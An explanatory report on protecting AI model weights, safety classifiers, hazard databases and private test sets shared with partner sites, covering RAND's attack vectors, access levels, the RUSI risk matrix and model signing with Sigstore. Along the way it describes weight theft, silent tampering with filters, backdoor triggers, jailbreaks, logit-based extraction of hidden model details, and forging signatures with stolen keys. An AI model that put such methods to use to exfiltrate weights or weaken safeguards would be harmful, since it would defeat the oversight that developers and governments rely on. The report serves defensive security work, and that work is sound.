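# Sharing model weights, safety filters and sensitive data with partner sites, and controlling who can change them

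## What do developers share with partner sites, and what has to be protected?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models let outside organisations work with their systems before and after release. Government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, cloud companies run them for customers, and private evaluators and academics look for faults the developer missed. These organisations need sensitive material for this work, and some of it ends up on machines the developer does not own. A partner site is any outside premises or computing environment that stores or uses such material.

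### Weights and the files around them

The most valuable item is the model's weights. A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers and an architecture, which is a fixed recipe for combining those numbers with a user's text to produce the next word. Training adjusts the numbers until the output is useful, and the finished numbers are called the weights, or parameters. Anyone who has the weights in usable form, the architecture and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge and can alter it.

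At one byte per parameter, the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up about one terabyte (TB), which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, a model of that size, in July 2025, and they take up 958.52 GB (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or just over half a byte per parameter, because developers can store the numbers at lower precision. Copying one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours.

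Stealing weights is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Hardware may not be much of an obstacle either. Willison relays a report from the developer Awni Hannun that a compressed Kimi K2 runs on two Apple M3 Ultra computers.

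Model weights are accompanied by smaller files, and those used for safety are called safety artifacts. A filter model, or classifier, is a second model that checks what users type or what the main model answers, and blocks or flags anything it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs such classifiers in real time and uses more powerful ones offline to find attempts to bypass its safeguards. A block list is a simpler tool that lists phrases, web addresses or file fingerprints a system must refuse. A hazard database holds dangerous material, such as the gene sequences of certain viruses, that a screening program compares requests against. A private test set is a collection of questions that its owner keeps secret, because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability they are supposed to measure.

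Developers also frequently share models with reduced or removed safeguards with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). The public version of a model would refuse many of the testers' questions, so they would learn about its refusals instead of its knowledge. Because the variant refuses less, it would also do more harm than the public version if it were stolen or leaked.

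Partner sites sometimes share their own sensitive data with the developer, which then has to protect it. For example, a government laboratory may own the hazard database, and an evaluator may own the test set.

### Who the partners are

Government institutes want access to models early enough for developers to fix the problems the institutes find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary arrangements under which AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, worked with Anthropic's systems at various stages of development. Anthropic shared non-public configurations,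 early safeguards and classifier data, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The same article reports that Anthropic later withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI until after launch, so a voluntary arrangement can lapse from one model to the next.

National laboratories bring knowledge that no AI company has or should have. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a nuclear classifier that the company developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and now runs on Claude traffic. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* also credits the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The government partners know how to recognize a worrying nuclear question, and Anthropic knows how to build a filter and has the conversations to run it on.

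A cloud host wants the weights and the filters that go with them to serve the model to paying customers from its own data centres. It needs to run the files all day but has no reason to look inside them.

Private evaluators sell or publish independent tests. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend; METR measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself; Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. To test whether a model could help build a weapon, an evaluator wants a version without safeguards. To test whether the safeguards hold under attack, an evaluator wants the filters in place and preferably some knowledge of how they work. Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators go without information they need. Academic researchers want much the same things but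 usually have less money for security.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort possible failures under three aims. Confidentiality means only the right people can see an item. Integrity means the item is exactly what its owner approved, and availability means the people who depend on it can use it when they need it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily protected AI facilities, lists all three as objectives. RAND limited its 2024 study to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It left out integrity and availability, which is a gap for anyone who has to keep files correct at many sites.

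For weights, confidentiality fails when an employee at a partner site copies the file onto a drive and leaves with it. Integrity fails when someone retrains the model so that it behaves normally until a secret phrase appears in the input. Availability fails when an institute's copy arrives damaged a week before launch and the tests do not happen. For a filter, confidentiality fails when an outsider obtains and studies it, and integrity fails when someone edits it so that it lets through questions about one poison. Availability fails when the filter crashes and the site must choose between running the model without it and not running the model.

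Which aim matters most also depends on the item. For weights, a leak is usually the worst case, because nobody can recall the file. A leaked filter lets an attacker privately test thousands of phrasings until some get through, but the developer can retrain the filter and send out a new version. A secretly altered filter is harder to recover from, because nobody knows it needs fixing. If someone alters the filter at the source, it fails at every site that uses it. Daily operation doesn't reveal the failure, because a filter that lets one kind of request through looks the same as one that has received no such requests.

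Hurel and colleagues similarly distinguish a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model for one session, from manipulation of the model itself, which persists and affects every later user. A leaked hazard database does harm directly because its contents are themselves hazardous. A leaked test set harms nobody at first, but scores rise and the owner may mistake the rise for progress.

### Reading, running, changing and passing on

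Protecting an item means deciding who may do what with it. Four permissions cover most cases: reading the item (seeing its contents), running it (giving it inputs and receiving outputs), changing it (writing new contents), and passing it on (giving it, or access to it, to someone else).

A developer can grant permission to read, run, change or pass on a model in any combination, but a partner that can read the weights can in practice do all four. It can copy the weights and, with suitable hardware, run, change and pass on the model even if the contract forbids it. A partner that just sends questions to a model on the developer's servers can only run it, which is why evaluators' access comes in graded levels. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. RAND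 counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral.

Changing a shared item can mean changing the master copy or changing a replica. The master copy is the one authoritative version, which only its publisher may change, and a replica is a copy at another site that follows the master. Tampering with the master affects everyone who trusts it, but the publisher can deny outsiders write access and make tampering detectable. No permission on the publisher's server can stop a partner from altering its own replica, though this affects only the partner and whoever receives the copy from it. For example, Hurel and colleagues recount that the maker of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals launched in 2023, took the openly published model GPT-J 6B and claimed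 to have fine-tuned it (trained it further) on data about malware, which left the published GPT-J unchanged. A publisher can at most ensure that such a copy cannot be mistaken for the original.

### Hashes, encryption, keys and signatures

A few standard cryptographic tools make it possible to check that distinction. A toy file containing the digits 3142 is enough to show how they work.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. A simple hash of the toy file, 3142, multiplies each digit by its position and adds the results: 3×1 + 1×2 + 4×3 + 2×4 = 25. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the sum becomes 28, and anyone who knows the original sum can detect the change. This hash is weak because a forger can find another file, such as 5042, with the same sum. Real hash functions produce such long numbers and scramble the input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find two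 files with the same hash. They work equally well on a terabyte of weights, and the hash still fits on one line.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right secret can read it. For example, adding 6 to each digit and dropping any tens turns 3142 into 9708, and a recipient who knows the secret is 6 can reverse this. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends encrypting weights both in storage and in transit. Simple encryption does not guarantee integrity, which means that the file has not been altered. An attacker who cannot read 9708 can still change the 9 to a 0, and the recipient will decrypt it to 4142 without any warning. Simple encryption also doesn't normally protect a file in use, because a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them.

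The secret number in that example, 6, is a key. Anyone who controls the key controls the file, so it is safer to give each site its own key. Suppose one site receives 3142 encrypted with the key 6, and another receives it encrypted with the key 4, as 7586. A thief who learns the first site's key cannot open the second site's copy by subtracting 6. Destroying a key makes an encrypted copy useless, provided that nobody kept a decrypted copy. This example has only ten possible keys, which an attacker could try in a minute, but real keys have far too many possible values to try them all. Keys can also come in pairs, with a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have.

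A signature uses such a pair to show who approved a file. Suppose the developer's private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The developer raises the file's hash, 25, to the power 7, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31, with the file as its signature. A partner raises 31 to the power 3, divides by 33, gets the remainder 25, and compares this with the hash it computes from the file it received. An altered file with hash 28 fails the check, and a forger without the private key cannot make a signature that matches. With numbers this small, the forger could work out the private key, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. Formats for signing models apply this procedure to whole sets of files. A valid signature shows that the key's holder approved these exact contents, but not that the file is safe or is the latest version.

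### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Cryptography is only as good as the people and machines that hold the keys. RAND interviewed 32 experts and searched for real cases in order to list the ways someone might steal weights. It arrived at 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system
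- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on a model's outputs
- unusual routes into data or networks, including wiretaps
- physical access, up to armed break-in and military takeover
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Several of the attack vectors RAND lists resemble sharing with partner sites: additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, physical access to devices in other locations, and vendors with access to information. Each new partner site adds a copy, a set of credentials and a group of employees, and a thief needs to compromise only the weakest of them.

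The experts also scored how feasible each attack is for five classes of attacker, and RAND matched a security level (SL) to each class. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also meets SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some measures that enter at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access logs; encryption where practicable |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Keys in a key management system; encryption in transit; monitoring of copies |
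| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive acts; interfaces that resist copying; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on output rate; hardware that protects data in use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

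RAND considers it critical, even at SL2, to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems. Sending copies to partners makes that advice harder to follow.

The scale is based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed far more about the lower levels than about SL4 and SL5. Their views on those two ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. RAND offered the levels as a rough calibration, not a compliance standard, and judged SL5 unachievable in 2024.

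Later work still uses the scale. Thiergart and colleagues take the term SL5 from it and aim to make that level attainable by 2028 or 2029. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) adapt the framework to the know-how behind models and count 44 attack vectors. People can pick up some of that know-how from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so an evaluator who learns how a model works may leave with valuable information without copying any files.

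## In what forms do partners get access, and what does each leave in their hands?

A developer can give a partner anything from a login to a complete copy of the weights. The table lists six forms of access, ordered roughly by how much the partner holds. The last column shows what the developer can switch off without the partner's help.

| Form of access | What the partner holds | What the partner can do | What the developer can switch off |
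|---|---|---|---|
| Queries over an interface | Its questions and the model's answers | Run the model | All further use |
| Interface with fine-tuning or internal readings | Questions, answers and readings | Run the model, read parts of it, change a variant on the developer's servers | All further use, including the variant |
| Visit to the developer's premises | Approved notes, and what visitors remember | Whatever the developer allows on its own machines | All further use |
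| Weights at a cloud host | Weights on machines the host owns | Run the model; administrators may be able to read or change it | New versions; existing copies only with technical controls |
| Gated download | A complete, usable copy | Read, run, change and pass on | Further downloads and new versions |
| Weights on the partner's own machines | Weights on machines the partner controls | Run the model; the rest depends on the installation | New versions; the installed copy only with technical controls |

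### Access over an interface

Outside evaluators often get only an application programming interface (API), which lets them send text to a model on the developer's servers and receive its answers. The developer can end this access by cancelling the partner's credentials. It can also replace the model behind the interface, which makes a test hard to repeat. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that lasting access to one version is important for independent replication.

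Evaluators call this black-box access because they see only what goes into the model and what comes out. It can still include much more than a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues list several extras that a developer can offer: versions of the model saved at different points in training, a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes it refuse, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to turn the filters off. The partner still holds no weights, but a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

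Black-box testing is poor at finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one in a hundred identical requests. An evaluator has to send the request about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once, because 0.99 to the power 300 is about 0.05. The evaluator also has to think of the right request first.

A richer interface, which evaluators call grey-box access, returns some of the model's internal numbers. A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the interface reports the logarithms of these probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, the evaluator can add up the logarithms for each token in the dangerous reply and learn that the reply's probability is 1%, without making 300 attempts.

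However, these readings also reveal how the developer built the model. Charnock and colleagues cite a technique that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2024. It works because a model calculates its scores from a much shorter internal list of numbers. If a model has a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an internal list of three numbers, each request produces 1,000 scores, but every set of scores is a weighted sum of the same three sets. An evaluator who collects ten sets can calculate that only three are independent, and so learns the length of the internal list, which developers usually keep secret.

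Some interfaces also offer fine-tuning. The partner uploads examples, the developer's servers train a variant of the model on them, and the partner queries that variant. The original model stays unchanged, and the developer can delete the variant afterwards. Evaluators want fine-tuning because it can bring out abilities that a model's safety training hides, and because ordinary customers sometimes have it too. For example, customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o.

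White-box access is the deepest kind. The evaluator can see and alter the model's internal state while it runs, inspect the filters separately, and set the fine-tuning objective. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer can provide much of this access through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers. This protection is incomplete, because detailed readings of the internal state make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, potentially including its weights.

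### A visit to the developer's premises

A developer can also invite evaluators to its offices to work on the company's computers. The visitors may read, run and change a great deal, but the files stay in the building and access ends when the visit does. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from industries that routinely admit outside inspectors, such as escorts, background checks, document reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically. They also mention banning wireless connections from visitors' own devices.

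Visits take time from the developer's staff, who may have little experience running them. An evaluator who works for several AI companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

### Weights at a cloud host

With a cloud host, the weights leave the developer's buildings. The host's customers still get only an interface, but its administrators control the machines that store the weights and run the model. Unless technical safeguards prevent it, they may be able to read or alter the files. The developer can stop sending new versions, but needs the host's cooperation to delete the copies already there. Special hardware can reduce this dependence, for example by reporting which software it is running (attestation).

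A host can also change how a model behaves without touching its weights, by altering the software that passes questions to the model and returns its answers. Hurel and colleagues call this serving-layer tampering. A partner that checks only the weights would miss it, because their hash would still match the developer's. Hurel and colleagues also describe access to infrastructure as the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

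### Gated downloads for researchers

In a gated download, a researcher applies by giving their name, institution and usually a purpose, and the developer decides whether to release the files to that person's account. The developer then has a record of who received a copy. Meta used such a process for LLaMA before the model leaked.

Once the download finishes, the researcher has all four permissions in practice. The developer can refuse later applications and withhold new versions, but cannot control the downloaded copy. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that users of openly published weights can keep running a model after its developer withdraws it; the same is true for users who had to apply for the files.

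Researchers want to download model weights because they can then repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and because the developer doesn't see their questions.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Weights on a partner's own machines raise the same problem, though the developer may take part in the installation. The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2025 the laboratory announced an agreement to install OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering, on its Venado supercomputer and to move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI and Microsoft were to deploy the model together, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025).

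Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was on the classified network and running o3 by August 2025. NNSA (2025), which oversees the laboratory, said only that the machine was running the latest o-series models. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and Los Alamos shares it with researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. Its planned work includes studying how plutonium ages and making sure there are effective guardrails against biological threats.

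The weights almost certainly moved to Venado, because the laboratory states that the model runs on Venado's own processors, which need the weights to run it. Who can read or change the weights there is not public. The laboratory's administrators may have an ordinary file that they could copy, or OpenAI may have installed the weights in a form that only its own software can open.

It is also not public how OpenAI delivers new versions or whether it can withdraw the model. Cancelling an account on its public servers would presumably have no effect on a machine on a classified network. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on safety. They might notice a misuse, but an advisory role does not in itself let OpenAI shut the model off.

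### Access levels and the RUSI risk matrix

Developers and evaluators have no agreed vocabulary for how much access an evaluator gets. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL), each combining a depth of access to the model with an amount of information about it:

- AL1: black-box access and minimal information
- AL2: grey-box access and substantial information
- AL3: white-box access and comprehensive information

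Hurel and colleagues' RUSI study adopts this scale, which measures how deeply someone can look into a model but gives little information about where the files are. An evaluator with AL3 access at the developer's offices may leave with no files. A scientist who types questions into o3 at Los Alamos may see no more than an AL1 evaluator does, even though the weights are on the laboratory's machine.

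The RUSI study separates reading a model's internals from writing to them. Someone with read access can look at the weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model produces while it works. Someone with write access can alter the activations, fine-tune the weights or modify the safety controls. The study then sorts the possible harms into seven risk categories:

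- model theft: an adversary gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers
- capability reconstruction: an adversary learns enough about how the developer made the model to build a similar one
- model manipulation: an adversary alters the model itself
- jailbreak or safety bypass: an adversary gets around the safety controls
- accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake
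- credential compromise: an adversary obtains a partner's passwords or access tokens
- access persistence: a partner's access outlasts its permission, and an adversary exploits it

An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers what can follow from the others, such as using the model in a real attack.

The study's matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism, and the attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash marks a combination rated not applicable.

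| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, write | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
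| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access carries the most risk, while queries and evaluation data carry the least overall. They still rate the jailbreak risk from queries as "high", because anyone who can query a model can look for wordings that get past its safeguards. Access to computing infrastructure is the only type with a rating for every risk in their table, which matters for any arrangement that involves a partner's machines.

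The matrix's dash for manipulation under read access makes sense only if the weights stay on the developer's servers, where a partner can read them but not alter them. A partner that can copy the file can alter the copy freely, and the matrix has no separate row for that case. The dash for persistence in the same row has a similar problem, because a copied file still works after the partner's account expires.

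The ratings come from expert judgement. The taskforce behind the study held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies and evaluation organisations. The study calls its ratings indicative and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Its real-world examples often come from outside model evaluation. Its example of credential compromise is a case in which thieves stole access tokens for a customer-service chatbot and used them to take companies' Salesforce data. This case shows the harm stolen tokens can cause, but it isn't evidence of how often evaluators' tokens are stolen.

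The study also leaves out openly published models and evaluation by government regulators. Its ratings therefore don't carry over directly to CAISI, the UK's AISI or a national laboratory, which may have much better physical security than a small evaluation company but are more attractive to foreign spies.

### Information and time

Evaluators need information and time as well as access to the model, according to Charnock and colleagues, who surveyed published evaluation reports and research on the subject. The information covers the training data and the developer's test results, safety measures and plans for deploying the model. If a model doesn't answer a question about a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) may forbid an answer. An evaluator who can read the system prompt has a better chance of telling which.

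Developers can share such information at different levels of detail. OpenAI, for example, gave the evaluator METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Such a statement takes little effort and reveals almost nothing, but METR has to trust that it is true. Full test reports and transcripts would let an evaluator look for mistakes, but they can contain hazardous details or describe weaknesses in the safeguards.

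An evaluator with only API access may therefore hold quite sensitive documents. The developer can cancel the API account in seconds, but the evaluator keeps any documents it has already saved. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing details the evaluation does not need, or keeping the material on servers that close after an agreed period, though readers could still take notes in either case.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With one to three weeks, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Over a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the evaluator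 tested.

### Government testing agreements

Governments have also negotiated access. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five US developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST. The agreements provide for testing in classified settings.

It is not public whether CAISI has received any weights, or whether the UK's AISI has received any under its voluntary agreements. A developer can keep even a model with reduced safeguards on its own servers and give the government's testers a login. Classified work makes a transfer more likely, because classified networks are normally separate from the public internet. However, a cloud company with classified data centres could also host the model.

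The US government has also started to influence who else gets access. The newsletter article *Held At The Door* reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 requires developers to give the government up to thirty days with their most capable models. It says OpenAI then previewed GPT-5.6 to about twenty organisations, after the government had approved each one. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) also describes customer-by-customer approval. OpenAI complied but objected that the arrangement kept the model from people who needed it, including those who defend computer systems. The government could exercise this control without holding the weights, because OpenAI could leave everyone else's accounts closed.

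### The White House request of September 2026

The same kind of control reached the UK AI Security Institute in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was existing policy for every new frontier model.

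How much access AISI lost is less clear. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, and AISI wrote in September that no organisation outside the US had that model. Anthropic appears to have been following the White House request but did not publicly confirm this. AISI did still test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a letter from AISI's director to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

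An institute that tests models over an interface is particularly vulnerable to such a request, because the developer only has to leave the next model off the institute's account. An institute with its own copy of an older model could keep studying that model, but it could not test the new one either.

The US changed course within weeks. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a reversal of American policy. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan said the institute was already testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in the September reports. Asked whether the arrangement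 would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

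## How does a partner know that its copy is the one the developer released?

A partner that runs a model on its own machines receives the weights as files, sometimes through a cloud host or download site that neither side owns. A fault could damage the files on the way, or an attacker could alter them. Model signing lets the partner detect either change when the files arrive.

The main open format for checking this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it within the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing tool in April, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format in June.

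### Hashing, signing and checking

The developer's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest, one per line, and signs the manifest. The developer sends the manifest and signature with the model in one small separate file, so the model's own files don't have to change. When the release arrives, the partner's copy of the tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

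Suppose a release has three files: weights containing 3142, a configuration file containing 11, and a tokenizer (the list of word pieces the model knows) containing 20. Each digit stands for one byte. The toy hash used earlier, which multiplies each digit by its position and adds the results, gives 25, 3 and 2. The manifest lists these three hashes, and hashing its digits gives 2×1 + 5×2 + 3×3 + 2×4 = 29. The developer again has the private key 7 and the public key 3 and 33. To sign the manifest, it raises 29 to the power 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 17, is the signature.

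Suppose someone changes one byte of the configuration file from 11 to 12. The partner raises the signature, 17, to the power 3 and divides by 33. The remainder is 29, which matches the manifest's hash, so the list is genuine. But the files now hash to 25, 5 and 2, which doesn't match the list, so the partner rejects the release and can see that the configuration file changed. If the attacker also edits the manifest to read 25, 5, 2, its hash becomes 35 while the signature still gives 29, and only someone with the private key can make a signature that fits the new list.

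Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a similar test on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2 2B. After the tester deleted the configuration file, the tool reported a signature mismatch.

Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat points out that someone could then combine genuine files from different releases, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the whole release as a single block would prevent this, but a partner that needed only one file would have to download and hash everything. A signed manifest avoids both problems. The partner should still check which files the manifest covers, because the signing tool lets a signer leave some out. The documentation for its Python library, Sigstore's *model_signing*, gives an example that skips the README file.

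The format also works for folders that contain no model. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes its use for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. A developer could sign a filter model, block list or hazard database in the same way.

### Time taken for large models

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) says that hashing a 100 GB model on a computer's main processor can take several minutes. At half a gigabyte per second, for example, 100 GB takes 3 minutes 20 seconds, and the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 takes 52 minutes. Copying Kimi K3 over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours, so checking it once on arrival adds fairly little time.

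The tool can also split large files into pieces and hash several at once. An early benchmark by Sigstore, the open-source project that maintains the tool, used one-gigabyte pieces on a machine with 48 virtual processors. If each processor hashed half a gigabyte per second, together they would hash Kimi K3 in just over a minute, but the disks would have to deliver 24 GB per second.

The speed of the check matters more if a site repeats it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking right after the download and ideally again just before loading the model into memory. The second check can catch changes an intruder makes to the files after the first.

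Even the later check leaves a small gap. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs note that the main processor usually hashes the weights and then passes them to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. An attacker who controls the machine could change the weights in between. They propose hashing on the GPU, which they expect to cut signing times from minutes to seconds. However, protecting the check itself from tampering depends on Intel hardware features that their paper lists as future capabilities.

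### Keys, certificates and accounts

The partner also needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the developer. The OMS tool supports several arrangements:

| Method | What the partner needs beforehand | What an attacker has to get | Checking without an internet connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key pair | The developer's public key | The private key | Works |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority's root certificate | A certified signing key, or control of the authority | Works, but news of a cancelled certificate arrives late |
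| Sigstore | Sigstore's root keys and the name of the developer's account | Access to the account | Works if the site has imported the root keys |

With a long-lived key pair, the developer signs releases with the same private key for years and gives each partner the matching public key, perhaps in person when they agree the contract. This suits a classified network because the partner can check the signature without connecting to anything outside the network. If the developer changes the key, though, it has to contact every partner.

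A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named organisation. The partner trusts the authority that issued the certificate, so the developer can change its signing key without contacting its partners. Large organisations often run their own authority. Others use a commercial one such as DigiCert, which issues certificates to many companies, so the partner also has to check whose certificate it is. For recent Granite models, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* lists the certificate fingerprints that must appear during a successful check.

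Sigstore removes the need for long-lived signing keys. To sign a model, a person or program logs in to an account, such as one with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. When checking the signature, the partner has to specify which account it expects, because anyone with an account can produce a valid signature.

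Sigstore also records each signing in a public transparency log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one root hash remains. In a log with eight entries, three hashes are enough to prove that the third entry is there: the hash of the fourth entry, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. The partner combines these with the third entry's own hash and checks that the result matches the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, so it fits easily in the signature file. Changing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept the earlier root can detect the change.

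Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for signing models. Sigstore records signings in a log. A developer, or someone who has taken over its account, could still sign two versions and send them to different partners. The log would contain both signings, but someone would have to check it to notice. Google's claim that the log makes it impossible to give different users different versions is therefore too strong. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the tool, tells signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

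A partner site with no internet connection can still check a Sigstore signature, because the certificate and the proof from the log come with the model. Staff have to bring in Sigstore's root keys by another route, and they cannot search the log for suspicious signings. The developer needs a connection to Sigstore's services when it signs. The developer can also run a private Sigstore on its own network, which keeps the signing of an unreleased model out of the public log, but outsiders then lose the chance to spot a forged signing.

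### Stolen signing keys

Someone who steals a long-lived private key can sign an altered model, and every partner's check will succeed. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2023) describe this problem for mobile apps, where a leaked key lets an attacker send malicious updates to an app that people already use. They also warn about insiders and developers who deliberately share keys with an app store.

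Recovery from a stolen signing key is slow because the developer has to persuade every partner to stop trusting the key. Partners must then decide what to do about models they already have. If the developer signed without a transparency log, the signatures don't prove when they were made, so a forgery may look as old as a genuine release. A log records the time of each entry, so partners can keep trusting signatures logged before the theft. A disconnected site will keep accepting forgeries until someone delivers notice of the theft.

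Developers can make the signing key harder to steal by keeping it in a hardware device that signs without revealing it. The OMS tool supports such devices, but an intruder who controls the attached computer may still be able to request signatures. Threshold signing, which requires several people to sign together, helps against a single intruder or insider.

Sigstore's keys are of little use to a thief because their certificates expire quickly. A thief would target the developer's account instead. The forged signing would appear in the log, but a partner could have installed the model before anyone noticed.

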